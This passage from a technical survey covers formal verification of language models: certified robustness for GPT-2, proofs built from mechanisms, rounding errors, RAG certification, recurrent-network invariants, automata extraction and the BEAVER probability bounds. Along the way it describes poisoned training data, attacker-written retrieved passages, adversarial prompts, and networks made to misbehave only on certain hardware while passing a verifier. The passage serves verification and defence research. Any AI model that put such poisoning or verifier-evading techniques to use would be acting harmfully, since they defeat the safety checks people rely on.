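At the largest radius, the paper also reports 90% for the comparison with the 20 most likely tokens alone, and attributes the drop to 40% to the cruder comparison. However, its appendix gets the 90% by adding the 20 certified prompts to the 25 that survived the search but received no certificate, on the assumption that those 25 failed only the cruder comparison. This sum by construction equals the 90% that survived the search, so the agreement between the two figures is not evidence that the method is precise.

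### Deeper layers and larger models

Other tests in the same work concern attention inside the network. They ask whether the token that a head attends to most stays the same throughout the cube. At a radius of 0.001, the share of cases certified falls quickly with depth and size:

| Model and layer | Certified | No change found by search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 70.2% | 72.7% |
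| GPT-2 small, second layer | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 small, third layer | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 13.5% | 83.1% |

The third row comes from one prompt and the last from three. In the deeper layers of both models, the analysis keeps 128 of the thousands of directions in which the input can move and merges the rest into the error allowance. Multiplying queries by keys then enlarges the error. The next-token test goes straight to the logits and skips this multiplication, which may be why it succeeds more often even though it covers all twelve blocks.

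GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, and its attention test took about 2,700 seconds per prompt. According to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, nobody had previously reported verification from input to output at the scale of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. No next-token certificate for a larger model seems to have appeared since. Open-weight models now reach about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small.

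### What "certified" means in these results

The guarantee depends on R being large enough, and the reported runs estimate R by sampling. The program computes the slopes at 30 points in the cube and sets R to the largest change it finds plus a safety margin. But a cube around eight GPT-2 token vectors has 6,144 dimensions. If the network curves sharply only where 20 particular coordinates are all above their original values, that region fills about a millionth of the cube, and 30 random points would almost certainly miss it.

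The paper defends the estimate by citing a closed-form bound that needs no sampling. This bound is the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a change. On a four-layer toy transformer, the sampled allowance was at most 1.33% of the closed-form bound. That comparison can't show that the allowance is large enough, because an allowance that was too small would also fall below the bound.

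Using the closed-form bound instead would make the proof sound but probably useless. At a radius of 0.01, the bound allows an error of 249 in each coordinate of the vectors entering the toy model's last layer. Normalisation already limits each coordinate's distance from a fixed offset to about 2.6 times its learned gain, so the bound excludes nothing.

The other defence of the output certificates is a search that found no counterexample to any of them in 450 combinations of input and radius, 150 of them for GPT-2. Two GPT-2 certificates had failed this search at a safety factor of 1.5, so the factor was raised to 2, which lowered the certified share at radius 0.002 from 54% to 40%. Because the factor was chosen to pass this search, passing it is weak evidence that the certificates would survive a stronger one.

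The published formula also has a problem that better sampling would not solve. It multiplies the error allowances of all outputs by one shared noise symbol. Suppose two logits can each be wrong by 0.1. One can be too high while the other is too low, which changes the gap between them by 0.2. The shared symbol forces the two errors to be equal, so they cancel in the gap, and the computed set can leave out real behaviours.

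The results of one attention test are contradictory. The test checks whether the most attended token keeps at least 20% of the attention. In GPT-2's first layer, at a radius of 0.005, the method certified this property in 85.4% of cases, but the property survived the search for counterexamples in only 44.8%. A valid proof and a valid counterexample can't both exist for the same case, yet the paper presents a similar gap at a smaller radius as an advantage of the method. If the two percentages cover the same cases, at least 40% of those cases have a false certificate. The next-token table has no such contradiction, but its figures are evidence of stability around 50 prompts, not proof.

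### Proofs that start from the mechanism

Another way to shorten a proof is to find out how the model computes its answer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. (This is a different Gross from the co-author of the model checking paper discussed earlier.) Each model has one attention head, no feed-forward layer, no normalisation and about 8,300 parameters.

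The theorems cover every prompt of this form, not just a small region around one prompt. Each gives a lower bound on the share of the 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, for which the model's top token is correct. The true share averages 99.92% across the models. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copy what they attend to.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
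|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the calculation separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof works because attention takes an average. An input with four different numbers can be simplified by keeping its largest and last numbers and filling the other places with at most one further number from it. If the model is right on every simpler input made this way, it is also right on the original input.

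The third proof saves more work but has to combine worst cases that may never occur together. For example, suppose a total is f + g, where f = y, g is −y plus a small term, and y lies between 0 and 10. Minimizing f and g separately gives a lower bound of about −10, although the total is always close to 0. Moving the average of g for each y into f first cancels the large terms and leaves only the small one. Without this step, the third proof establishes only 34.9%.

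Knowing the mechanism doesn't remove every error of this kind. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and the product is close to a very simple matrix. When Gross and colleagues simplified each factor separately, every error was small, but they had to assume in the proof that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The error bound was then orders of magnitude above the real error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect that large networks often have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, understanding the main mechanism would not be enough for a short proof about a deep model.

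In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) rebuilds part of a model to make a proof possible. The starting model is the size of GPT-2 small but is not the released model. Piecewise-linear functions replace its softmax and usual feed-forward activation function, and further training removes its normalisation. The task is to choose whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a quotation.

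Somani replaced the learned queries and keys of two attention heads with short programs, which decide where to attend from the identities and positions of the tokens. Retraining changed only the matrices through which these heads read and write. The circuit in the final proof needs just one of the two heads:

```
token vectors → first feed-forward part → program head → logits
```

The proof sets all other contributions to zero and works through 1,280 listed prompts in exact fractions. On every prompt, the circuit gives the correct mark a higher logit than the wrong one, and changes to irrelevant content don't affect the choice. Removing any of the three connections makes the circuit fail on 640 prompts. Running the circuit on each prompt would be enough to check the choices themselves, as Somani notes, but the proof also covers infinitely many small changes to the final internal vector. Because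 no normalisation follows that vector, the largest safe change to each coordinate has an exact formula:

```
safe radius = (lead of the correct mark) / Σ_k |u_k − v_k|
```

Here u and v are the output vectors of the two marks. The smallest safe radius over the 1,280 prompts is 0.0151, above the target of 0.01.

The proof doesn't cover the released GPT-2 or the whole rebuilt network. In tests, the rebuilt network chose the correct mark on all 1,280 prompts, but the proof doesn't guarantee this. The proof also compares only two tokens, so a third token could still be the most likely. Before the replacement, deleting both heads still left 1,256 of the 1,280 choices correct, so the network has another route to the answer, which the proof doesn't describe. The circuit also fails on at least one input outside the list.

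Somani first looked for a small circuit in the network without installing programs. The best candidate for quotation marks had 17 connections and got one of 512 new prompts wrong. For a similar task with brackets, the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads.

### Rounding, batching and guessed tokens

A correct proof about exact arithmetic may not apply to the program that a company runs, because computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the answer. For example, in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

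*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) argues that a verifier that ignores rounding offers no guarantee against someone who chooses malicious inputs or network weights. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that computing the proof more precisely doesn't help, because the result still describes the real-number model and not the deployed one. Because the order of additions can depend on the hardware and software, an attacker can design a network that behaves badly only in certain environments and looks safe to a verifier that ignores the environment.

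Rounding also changes ordinary text, with no attacker involved. Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, measured how often this happens with Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, in bfloat16. They used greedy decoding, so in exact arithmetic each prompt has one possible output. Their reference run produced one token per pass, and they compared it with three common ways of serving the model:

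| How the model runs | Texts that differ from the reference |
|---|---|
| Checking four guessed tokens in one pass | 60% |
| Padding the prompt to a standard length | 68% |
| Processing four prompts together | 69% |

The first row is a form of speculative decoding. A method that needs little compute guesses the next few tokens, and the model checks them together and keeps those that match the tokens it would have produced itself. Each percentage is based on 150 prompts and texts of up to 128 tokens. Repeating the reference run on 60 prompts gave the same texts, so the differences come from the way the model runs. With guessed tokens, the share of texts that had changed rose from 32% by the 64th token to 60% by the 128th.

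All 296 first changes occurred where the top token led by at most 0.375, while the median lead over all positions was 3.12. In 39% of cases, the two best tokens were exactly tied. Near ties are common because bfloat16 can store only multiples of 0.125 for numbers between 16 and 32. The two GPT-2 certificates that the search broke had leads below 0.012, so even a valid proof of such a lead would mean little for a model running in bfloat16.

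A proof could allow for rounding by requiring a larger lead. If every way of running the model keeps each logit within e of its exact value, a top token whose proved lead exceeds 2e stays on top. Proving a small enough e is hard because a worst-case analysis has to assume that rounding errors in all layers add up. Khan and Kumar R take their bound of 0.375 for rounding noise from measurements. It is the 99th percentile on 42 prompts, and the largest noise they saw was 1.375. Even requiring a lead above 0.375 would exclude about 11% of positions, or roughly 14 tokens in an average text.

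Another option is to fix how the computation runs. When every pass after the prompt processed exactly five positions, with filler where necessary, Khan and Kumar R got the same text with and without guessed tokens on all 100 prompts they tried. This took no more passes than ordinary speculative decoding. However, 66 of these texts differed from the one-token reference, so a certificate for one version would not apply to the other. These measurements come from one graphics card and one small model, and other hardware may give different rates.

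## From one token to a whole text

Suppose an analysis has proved which next tokens a model can pick under greedy decoding, for every prompt in some set. To bound a whole text, it has to repeat this step for each new token, with each prompt now followed by the tokens the model picked for it. If some prompts lead to "yes" and others to "no", the analysis can split, treating the two groups as separate cases, or join, drawing one shape around both groups and continuing with that shape.

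Both options look bad. Splitting can multiply the number of cases at every step. Joining keeps a single case, but the joined set contains inputs that the model never receives, and each further pass adds more of them until the bound excludes nothing. Wadhwa and colleagues expect a similar result in their introduction, but don't test it. They say that existing symbolic methods, applied to the generation loop, would either fail to scale to language models or give vacuous over-approximations. Each part of the argument has exceptions.

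### When every prompt gives the same token

If all prompts in the set lead to the same token, the analysis can append that token to the whole set and run again without splitting or joining. If this works ten times in a row, every prompt produces the same ten tokens.

Certificates that take the earlier tokens as fixed are enough for this proof. Suppose each of the ten positions has such a certificate, but some prompt still produces a different text. At the first position where the text differs, all earlier tokens match, so that position's certificate applies and rules out the difference.

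Ghitu and Wicker use the same reasoning for poisoned training data. In one experiment they divide the data into 20 parts, fine-tune a model on each, and let the 20 models vote on every token. An attacker who alters k training examples can change at most k votes, so the winning token is certain to stay the same if it leads the runner-up by at least 2k + 1 votes. The guarantee extends to a whole text only if every token in it has such a lead.

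With OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and one altered example, the basic voting rule certified the first token for 94.6% of test prompts, but the certified part of the text averaged only 6.1 tokens. A more elaborate rule raised that average to 8.1. If every later token had been as likely to be certified as the first, the basic rule would have averaged about 18 tokens, provided the texts were long enough. With nine altered examples, the basic rule requires all 20 models to agree. It then certified the first token for 45.5% of prompts, and the certified part averaged half a token.

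Changes to a prompt may have a larger or smaller effect than changes to training data, but near ties are a problem for both. In Khan and Kumar R's tests, the top token's lead was no more than 0.375 at about 11% of positions. If near ties are spread evenly and a set of prompts can shift the lead by that amount, the prompts will produce the same text for only about eight tokens on average.

### Splitting into cases

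If two tokens remain possible at every step, there are about a million cases after 20 tokens and 10³⁰ after 100. Each case also needs its own set of prompts. If the two tokens are "yes" and "no", the "yes" case would ideally contain only the prompts that lead to "yes", but the boundary between those prompts and the rest depends on the whole network and rarely has a simple shape. Keeping the full set of prompts in both cases is sound, but the analysis then also covers impossible combinations, such as "yes" appended to a prompt that leads to "no".

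The number of cases stays manageable if most steps allow only one token. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a question-answering system designed with this in mind. RobustRAG answers from retrieved passages, such as web pages, and an attacker may have written up to k′ of them. The attacker's passages can contain any text, so the set of possible inputs is infinite.

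In one version, the model reads each passage separately and gives probabilities for the next token, which the system adds up. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a threshold η, the system picks the top token. Otherwise it picks the token that the model would write without any passages. Since no probability exceeds 1, a malicious passage can add at most 1 to a token's total. Let A and B be the two highest totals from the honest passages alone. The rule then implies

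```
A − B  >  k′ + η                    only the top token is possible
k′ − η  ≤  A − B  ≤  k′ + η         the top token or the no-passage token
A − B  <  k′ − η                    the attacker may be able to force another token
```

The certification procedure starts with an empty text and follows every possible next token, branching when there are two. If the attacker never gets a free choice, this produces a finite list of every answer the system can give, and the procedure then scores the worst one. If η is at least k′, the attacker cannot get a free choice, so no step has more than two branches.

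Another version of RobustRAG collects keywords from the separate answers and prompts the model to write a final answer from the frequent ones. Its certification procedure checks every combination of keywords that the attacker could add or leave out, but gives no guarantee when there are more than 15 such keywords. On the question-answering dataset RealtimeQA, Xiang and colleagues report certified correct answers for 38% of questions, compared with 71% answered correctly when there is no attack. Their experiments mostly assume one malicious passage in ten.

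These certificates require no analysis of the network's layers, because the attacker's text never shares an input with the honest passages. In an ordinary prompt, a changed word can affect every later position through attention, so there is no equivalent of the limit of 1 per passage. The method also relies on greedy decoding, because under full sampling every token is possible at every step and splitting produces the entire generation tree.

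### Joining into one set

Like the boxes around synonyms, the smallest box around the vectors for "yes" and "no" also contains points that are not the vectors of any token. A zonotope can store just the line segment between the two vectors, but a nonlinear network may do things at the midpoint that it does at neither end. An analysis can avoid such points by keeping a list of the two tokens, as Ataei's exact algorithm does for an attention head in the first layer. In later layers, the list would need an entry for every combination of tokens.

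Joined sets don't always grow without limit, as two small loops show:

```
h ← 0.5h + x,  x in [−1, 1]               from h = 0, h stays within [−2, 2]
(u, v) ← ((u − v)/√2, (u + v)/√2)         both intervals grow by a factor of √2 per pass
```

The second loop only rotates a point by 45 degrees, so the point never moves further from the origin. But the analysis encloses the rotated square in an upright box, which is wider than the square, so the computed ranges grow with each pass. If both coordinates start in [−1, 1], the ranges are 1,024 times as wide after 20 passes. In the first loop, each pass halves the old uncertainty, so the range need not grow when the new input is added. Whether a join stays useful depends on whether the real computation shrinks differences faster than the analysis adds to them.

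In a transformer, normalisation bounds this growth, but under full sampling a joined set can stop growing and still fail to rule out any text. Transformers also have no fixed-size memory to store the joined set in. Each new token adds a position with its own keys and values, so texts of different lengths have different numbers of vectors and can't be contained in a single box.

### Unrolling and invariants in recurrent networks

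Recurrent networks don't have this problem because they store all their information about earlier inputs in a state vector of fixed length. At each step, the network computes a new state from the old state and the next input.

The direct way to verify such a network is to unroll the loop, making one copy of the network for each step and feeding the state from each copy into the next. The result is an ordinary network that computes the same function, so existing verifiers can handle it in principle. But a hundred steps make the network a hundred times as large, and in the worst case the time for exact verification grows exponentially with size.

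Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid making copies. One of their examples has a single memory value m, which starts at 0, and an input x between −3 and 3:

```
m ← max(0, m + x)
```

The goal is to prove that m stays below 16 for five steps. The proof uses the bound m ≤ 3(t − 1) before step t. This holds at t = 1 because m is 0. If it holds before step t, then after that step m is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the bound for step t + 1. After five steps, m is therefore at most 15.

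An inductive invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every pass. Any sound join for a loop needs one, in the form of a set that contains the starting state and every state that one pass can produce from a member of the set. In the example, the set grows with t, but it can also stay the same at every step, like [−2, 2] in the first of the two small loops.

Jacoby and colleagues search automatically for bounds of the form α(t − 1). Their program uses an ordinary verifier to check whether one step preserves the bound and whether the bound implies the desired property. It loosens the bound if the first check fails and tightens it if only the second fails. On a small network run for 180 steps, the program took 2.5 seconds, whereas a tool based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours.

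They also tested six networks that identify a speaker from a voice recording, each with about 220 neurons. The program proved 67% of 2,850 properties and left the others undecided. It generally proved fewer properties as the number of steps rose from 2 to 20, because the straight-line bounds keep widening while the network's real values usually don't grow much. The argument against joining implies this widening, but in these tests it was slow enough for most proofs to succeed.

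*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) keeps the steps linked instead of joining them. Its verifier, Prover, handles LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network that multiplies two curved functions together at each step. To bound such a product, Prover fits a plane to sampled points and then shifts it by its largest violation anywhere in the region, which makes the bound sound even though it started from samples. Prover then works backwards from the output, as DeepPoly does in ordinary networks, but through all the time steps.

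Tight planes for each product don't guarantee a tight final bound. In a one-step example where the goal is to show that one output always exceeds another, the planes with the smallest average gap prove only that the difference is at least −0.11. Prover then computes several planes for each product and tunes a mixture of them to raise the final bound above zero. Later verifiers did much the same for query–key products in transformers. Ryou and colleagues used Prover to verify classifiers of speech, images and motion-sensor data.

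The inputs to these classifiers come from a recording or a sensor, so the analyst knows their possible values in advance. A language model's next input, however, is the token it has just produced. An analysis can allow every token as the next input, which is sound for any decoding rule, but then it has to prove that the invariant holds after even the most unlikely token.

### A join that works

In the toy model, a very coarse join gives a useful bound under full sampling. Merge all unfinished texts of one or more tokens into a single state, whatever their length or last token. According to the model's table, the next token in this state has the following probabilities:

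```
a:      0.2 to 0.5
b:      0.1
end:    0.4 to 0.7
```

Let h be the probability that b appears at some point from here on. The model writes b immediately with probability 0.1. If it writes a instead, the text is still in the merged state, so the same bounds on h apply again:

```
highest:    h = 0.1 + 0.5h        so h = 0.2
lowest:     h = 0.1 + 0.2h        so h = 0.125
```

The first token is b with probability 0.3 and a with probability 0.6. The probability that a text contains at least one b therefore lies between 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.375 and 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42. The true value is 0.375. The upper bound is too high because it uses the 0.5 chance of a that applies only right after a b, even though no b has appeared yet.

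Two short equations cover infinitely many texts, with no limit on length. If length is limited, the upper bound still holds, but the true probability may fall slightly below 0.375 because a text can reach the limit before its first b.

The upper bound works for any model with a merged state of this kind. Suppose that after every text in the state, the chance of a forbidden token is at most β and the chance of the end token is at least s. Then

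```
h ≤ β + (1 − β − s) · h        so        h ≤ β / (β + s)
```

With β = 0.1 and s = 0.4, this again gives 0.2. If at most n more tokens can follow, h is also at most nβ.

The hard part is proving small enough values of β and large enough values of s for a real model. The limits from the output layer hold after every text, but with the earlier illustrative figures they give only h ≤ 0.99999999999996, which is too weak to be useful.

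Better values may not exist for such a broad state. Suppose the forbidden token is "bleach" and the goal is to keep its probability below 1% over 500 tokens. The bound nβ then requires β to be at most 0.00002 after every text in the state. But under full sampling, the state contains every text the model can write, including one that ends "to whiten the towels, add a cup of". "Bleach" is a likely next word there, even if the model almost never writes that text.

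An analysis could put such texts in a separate state and count any step into that state as a violation. The upper bound then includes the chance of reaching that state, which may be tiny. But the analysis needs a description of the remaining texts that it can check against the network's arithmetic, and a proof that the next step from any of them is unlikely to leave the group. In the toy model, the last token is a complete description. No one seems to have published such a description, with a proof, for a trained transformer.

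### Automata extracted from networks

Analysts can look for a good merged state by learning it from the network's behaviour. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and token. If a network behaves like a small automaton, analysts can study the automaton instead.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts automata from recurrent networks that read a word and accept or reject it. A learning algorithm called L* runs the network on selected words and proposes an automaton. To check the proposal, the method divides the network's state space into regions and builds a second automaton with one state per region. If the two automata disagree on any words, the method runs the network on those words. The result either corrects the proposal or shows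 that a region needs to be split. The process ends when the two automata agree.

This agreement doesn't prove that either automaton matches the network, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge. The method determines where a region leads by following a single state vector from it. Suppose a region contains the values from 0 to 1, and the next letter sends 0.3 to region A and 0.9 to region B. If the method follows 0.3, its automaton has no transition to B. An over-approximation would need transitions to both, and finding them all requires bounding where the network sends the whole region, using the same kind of set calculation as in the layers of a transformer.

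Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on random languages that small automata can recognise, and their method recovered the exact language in 36 cases. In another case, it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly, an example of false agreement.

The method is more reliable at finding errors, because each counterexample is an actual run of the network. One network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words, but the method soon found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". The method didn't find a good summary of that network, and an automaton with 134 states did little better than chance on the training words.

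### Weighted automata and the Hankel matrix

A weighted automaton assigns a number to each text instead of accepting or rejecting it. It multiplies a starting vector by one matrix for each token and then by a final vector:

```
f(w₁ w₂ … w_n) = ν · M(w₁) · M(w₂) · … · M(w_n) · τ
```

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose a way to build such automata from transformers. It uses the Hankel matrix, a table with a row for each possible beginning of a text and a column for each possible continuation. The entry is the value of f for the two combined. If f is the probability of a finished text, part of the toy model's table is:

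| Beginning | then nothing | then a | then b |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| a | 0.42 | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| b | 0.12 | 0.105 | 0.012 |
| aa | 0.084 | 0.0168 | 0.0048 |

The last row is 0.2 times the row for a. The beginnings a and aa therefore have the same possible futures in the same proportions, so one state can represent both. The row for b is not a multiple of these, so b needs another state. The full table is infinite, but all its rows are linear combinations of just three, so its rank is 3. By a classical theorem, the rank is the smallest number of states a weighted automaton can use to compute f.

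When a model's states are unknown, the method fills in the table for beginnings and continuations of up to θ tokens. It then uses a singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a matrix by one of lower rank, to find the r most important directions. It obtains each token's matrix from another table, in which that token stands between the beginning and the continuation.

Agarwal and colleagues connect this method to transformers by rewriting attention as a recurrence that reads the keys and values one at a time and updates a weighted average. Their theorem covers a single attention layer without a feed-forward part or normalisation. The recurrence also uses the last token's query from the first step, so a network that reads a text before its last token is known would have to run a separate recurrence for every possible last token.

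The published formula also appears to contain an error. Its final step divides by the total attention weight, although the running average is already normalised. For a text of one token with value v₁, attention returns v₁, but the formula gives v₁ / exp(q · k₁). Removing the division corrects the formula.

The computation required is a greater obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, there are about 2.5 billion beginnings and as many continuations, so the table has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues say this exponential growth has kept them from testing the method on real transformers.

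Their theorem guarantees an exact result only for texts of up to θ tokens, and only if the automaton has as many states as the table's rank. With fewer states, it bounds the error for each text separately, and even tiny errors can add up. There are about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ texts of three tokens, so an error of 10⁻¹² on each would total about 125, while the probabilities of all texts add up to 1. For texts longer than θ tokens, the theorem assumes that their total probability is small, which is false for a model that usually writes paragraphs.

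Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether a model's output matches a known automaton. It compares samples from the model with the automaton's probabilities and is meant to accept if the differences, summed over all texts, are less than ε. As stated, the test would have to distinguish sums just below ε from sums just above it, which no finite sample can do reliably. The standard test it relies on distinguishes ε/3 from ε.

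A proof that the total difference is at most ε would make the automaton a sound bound, because the probability of any property could differ by at most ε/2 between the automaton and the model. A statistical test can accept by mistake, so its conclusion holds only with a chosen level of confidence. It also can't rule out rare violations. With ε = 0.02, an automaton that never violates a property can be accepted as a match for a model that violates it in 1% of its texts.

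## Bounding the probability of a property by exploring the generation tree

For a single prompt, an analysis doesn't need an automaton that summarises the model. It can run the model itself on one unfinished text at a time and keep an exact record of how much probability it hasn't examined yet. The procedure is short:

1. Start with the empty text, which has probability 1, and mark it as unresolved.
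2. Take the unresolved text with the highest probability.
3. If that text is unfinished, run the network once and replace the text with all its one-token continuations, each with its own probability. If it is finished, let the checker accept or reject it.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the computing budget runs out or every unresolved text is unlikely enough.

The total probability of the unresolved texts is the unresolved mass. At any point, the bounds on the probability of the property are

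```
L = total probability of the accepted texts
U = L + unresolved mass
```

The true probability equals L if every unresolved text ends in a violation, and U if none does.

In the toy model, the property "contains no b" has the probability 0.625, and the analysis rejects a text as soon as a b appears:

| Network runs | Accepted | Rejected | Unresolved | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | [0.1, 0.7] |
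| 2 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.12 | [0.52, 0.64] |
| 3 | 0.604 | 0.372 | 0.024 | [0.604, 0.628] |
| 4 | 0.6208 | 0.3744 | 0.0048 | [0.6208, 0.6256] |

Each run after the first divides the unresolved mass by five, because the model follows an a with another a with probability 0.2.

The bounds are sound because next-token probabilities add up to 1, so extending a text divides its probability among its continuations. Every finished text the model can write is accepted, rejected, or a continuation of exactly one unresolved text. All accepted texts have the property, so P(φ) is at least L. Any other text with the property must continue an unresolved one, and the total probability of such texts can't exceed the unresolved mass, so P(φ) is at most U.

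The earlier result that full sampling can produce every text still applies to this method. The accepted texts and all continuations of the unresolved ones together over-approximate the set of texts that have the property. After four runs on the toy model, this over-approximation is still infinite, but the unexamined texts in it have a total probability of only 0.0048. The interval from L to U over-approximates a single number, the probability of the property. In O'Hearn's terms, the analysis keeps every path and discards information about what happens after an unresolved text.

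### Taking the likeliest text first

Wadhwa and colleagues implement this procedure in BEAVER. The first version, from December 2025, required that later text could never undo a violation. The current version accepts any deterministic checker and uses early rejection only as a shortcut. It also includes a proof that exploring the most likely text first is optimal in one respect.

In the theorem, the analysis reaches a tolerance ε, such as 0.001, when no unresolved text has a probability above ε. Since a text is never more likely than its beginning, any method that extends one text per network run must extend every unfinished text with a probability above ε to reach the tolerance. Extending the most likely text first extends only these texts. Fewer than 1/ε texts of any given length can have a probability above ε, so with a limit of 32 tokens and ε = 0.001, the analysis needs fewer than 32,000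 runs.

But ε limits each unresolved text separately, and many small probabilities can have a large sum. In the shell-command example, each text left unresolved at the end has a probability of at most 0.08, but their total probability is 0.33. The likeliest-first rule also doesn't necessarily shrink the interval as fast as possible, even though it reaches the tolerance in the fewest runs. Suppose two unresolved texts have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The first can continue in a thousand equally likely ways, while the second is always followed by the end token. Extending the second would immediately resolve 0.4 of the probability, but the rule extends the first and resolves nothing.

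Two other selection rules needed 1.3 to 2.4 times as many runs to reach the tolerance, but usually left fewer prompts undecided. The theorem also covers only methods that examine one text at a time, so it does not apply to merging many unfinished texts into one state, as in the toy model.

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, even storing all continuations takes too much memory. At each step, BEAVER keeps the 500 most likely tokens, or fewer if those cover 99% of the probability. It stores at most 10,000 unresolved texts. It adds the probability of everything it drops to the upper bound U, so the bounds remain sound. This raises U by 0.002 to 0.024 on average, depending on the task.

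### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks:

- **Email addresses.** The prompt lists five people from the Enron email archive with their addresses, then gives another name. A response violates the property if it contains any of 3,294 Enron addresses.
- **Insecure code.** The model continues a C or C++ program that stops just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. The checker looks for known insecure patterns.
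- **Toxicity.** The model completes a provocative sentence, and a classifier scores the result.

Responses have at most 16 tokens in the first task and 32 in the other two. Each prompt also contains instructions that push the model to comply, for example by presenting the request as routine data recovery. The results therefore describe how the models behave under attack, which may differ from ordinary use. The table shows how many of 300 prompts BEAVER classified as risky (U below 0.9), safe (L at least 0.9) or undecided:

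| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts for toxicity, but about as many as most of the other models for insecure code. For insecure code, 40–54% of the prompts remained undecided. On the email task, all five models wrote a listed address with a probability of about one half on average. They may not have memorised these addresses, since a model can sometimes guess one from the pattern in the five examples.

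An email prompt took 3.5 seconds on average, and a prompt from either of the other tasks took about two minutes. Because the program worked on 32 prompts at once, it finished all 300 prompts of a task in under 25 minutes on one H100 graphics card (two cards for the largest model). For toxicity, the classifier took up 73% of the running time because it runs on every text the analysis stores.

These results are for full sampling at temperature 1, but the procedure also works with the probabilities from other decoding rules. Sharper rules make the analysis easier because they concentrate the probability on fewer texts. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, lowering the temperature to 0.7 and limiting each step to at most 20 tokens covering 80% of the probability reduced the undecided prompts from 144 to 9. The average number of runs fell from about 1,130 to 305, and 102 prompts were still risky. With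 greedy decoding, 85 of the 300 responses violated the property.

The proof assumes the computed probabilities are exact, but rounding makes them vary slightly between runs. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the same analysis, 3 to 6 of 300 classifications changed. A bound very close to 0.9 is therefore not enough to classify a prompt with certainty.

### A sampling verifier that is also sound

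The main baseline is a verifier that draws whole responses at random. For each new response, it looks up the exact probability and adds it to L if the response has the property, or subtracts it from U if not. The bounds are sound, but repeated responses don't tighten them. In an early version of the shell-command example, ten samples took 34 network runs and gave only four different responses, with bounds of 0.448 and 0.93.

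On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky with less than a quarter of the network runs. On insecure code, it certified only 1.2 times as many. On the email task, the two methods' counts of risky prompts differed by at most one for each model, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many runs. The first version was tested on different tasks, including mathematics problems in place of toxicity. Wadhwa and colleagues reported that it produced bounds 6 to 8 times tighter than the baselines and found 3 to 4 times as many high-risk cases.

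The large gain on toxicity probably comes from early rejection. Toxic responses of 32 tokens vary so much that each has a tiny probability, and the sampling verifier subtracts only that probability from U. BEAVER subtracts the total probability of all responses that begin with the same toxic words. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER's average upper bound was 0.317, and the sampling verifier's was 0.954.

### Markov chains and the discarded probability

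A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and a generation tree becomes one if each unfinished text counts as a state. Programs called probabilistic model checkers compute exact probabilities for such systems, given queries in a logic called PCTL, such as "what is the probability of ever reaching a state labelled biased?" On a tree, the computation is a single pass from the leaves to the root, so the benefit of using a model checker is its convenient language for stating properties. The precision of the answer depends on how much of the tree the chain contains.

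LLMchecker, the 2025 tool by Gross and colleagues, builds a chain for the reduced process described earlier, which follows only the most likely tokens. Its answers are exact for that process but can be far from the true values for the full model. In one test, Mistral-7B continued "The player won because" with five more tokens. At each step, the chain kept the most likely tokens until they covered 80% of the probability, up to a maximum of 15 tokens. It gave a probability of 0.0365 for text that leans towards male terms and 0.0030 for text that leans towards female terms. But a process that loses 20% of its probability at each of five steps loses 67% in total. Depending on the discarded texts, either probability could be as high as about 0.7 for the full model, so the result doesn't prove that the model favours male terms.

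A high probability in the reduced process is more informative, because the kept texts have their original probabilities. Given the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, Gemma-7B in the reduced process produced five tokens that closely matched the novel's text with probability 0.33, so the full model must do so with at least that probability.

Spieker and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem that accounts for the discarded probability:

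```
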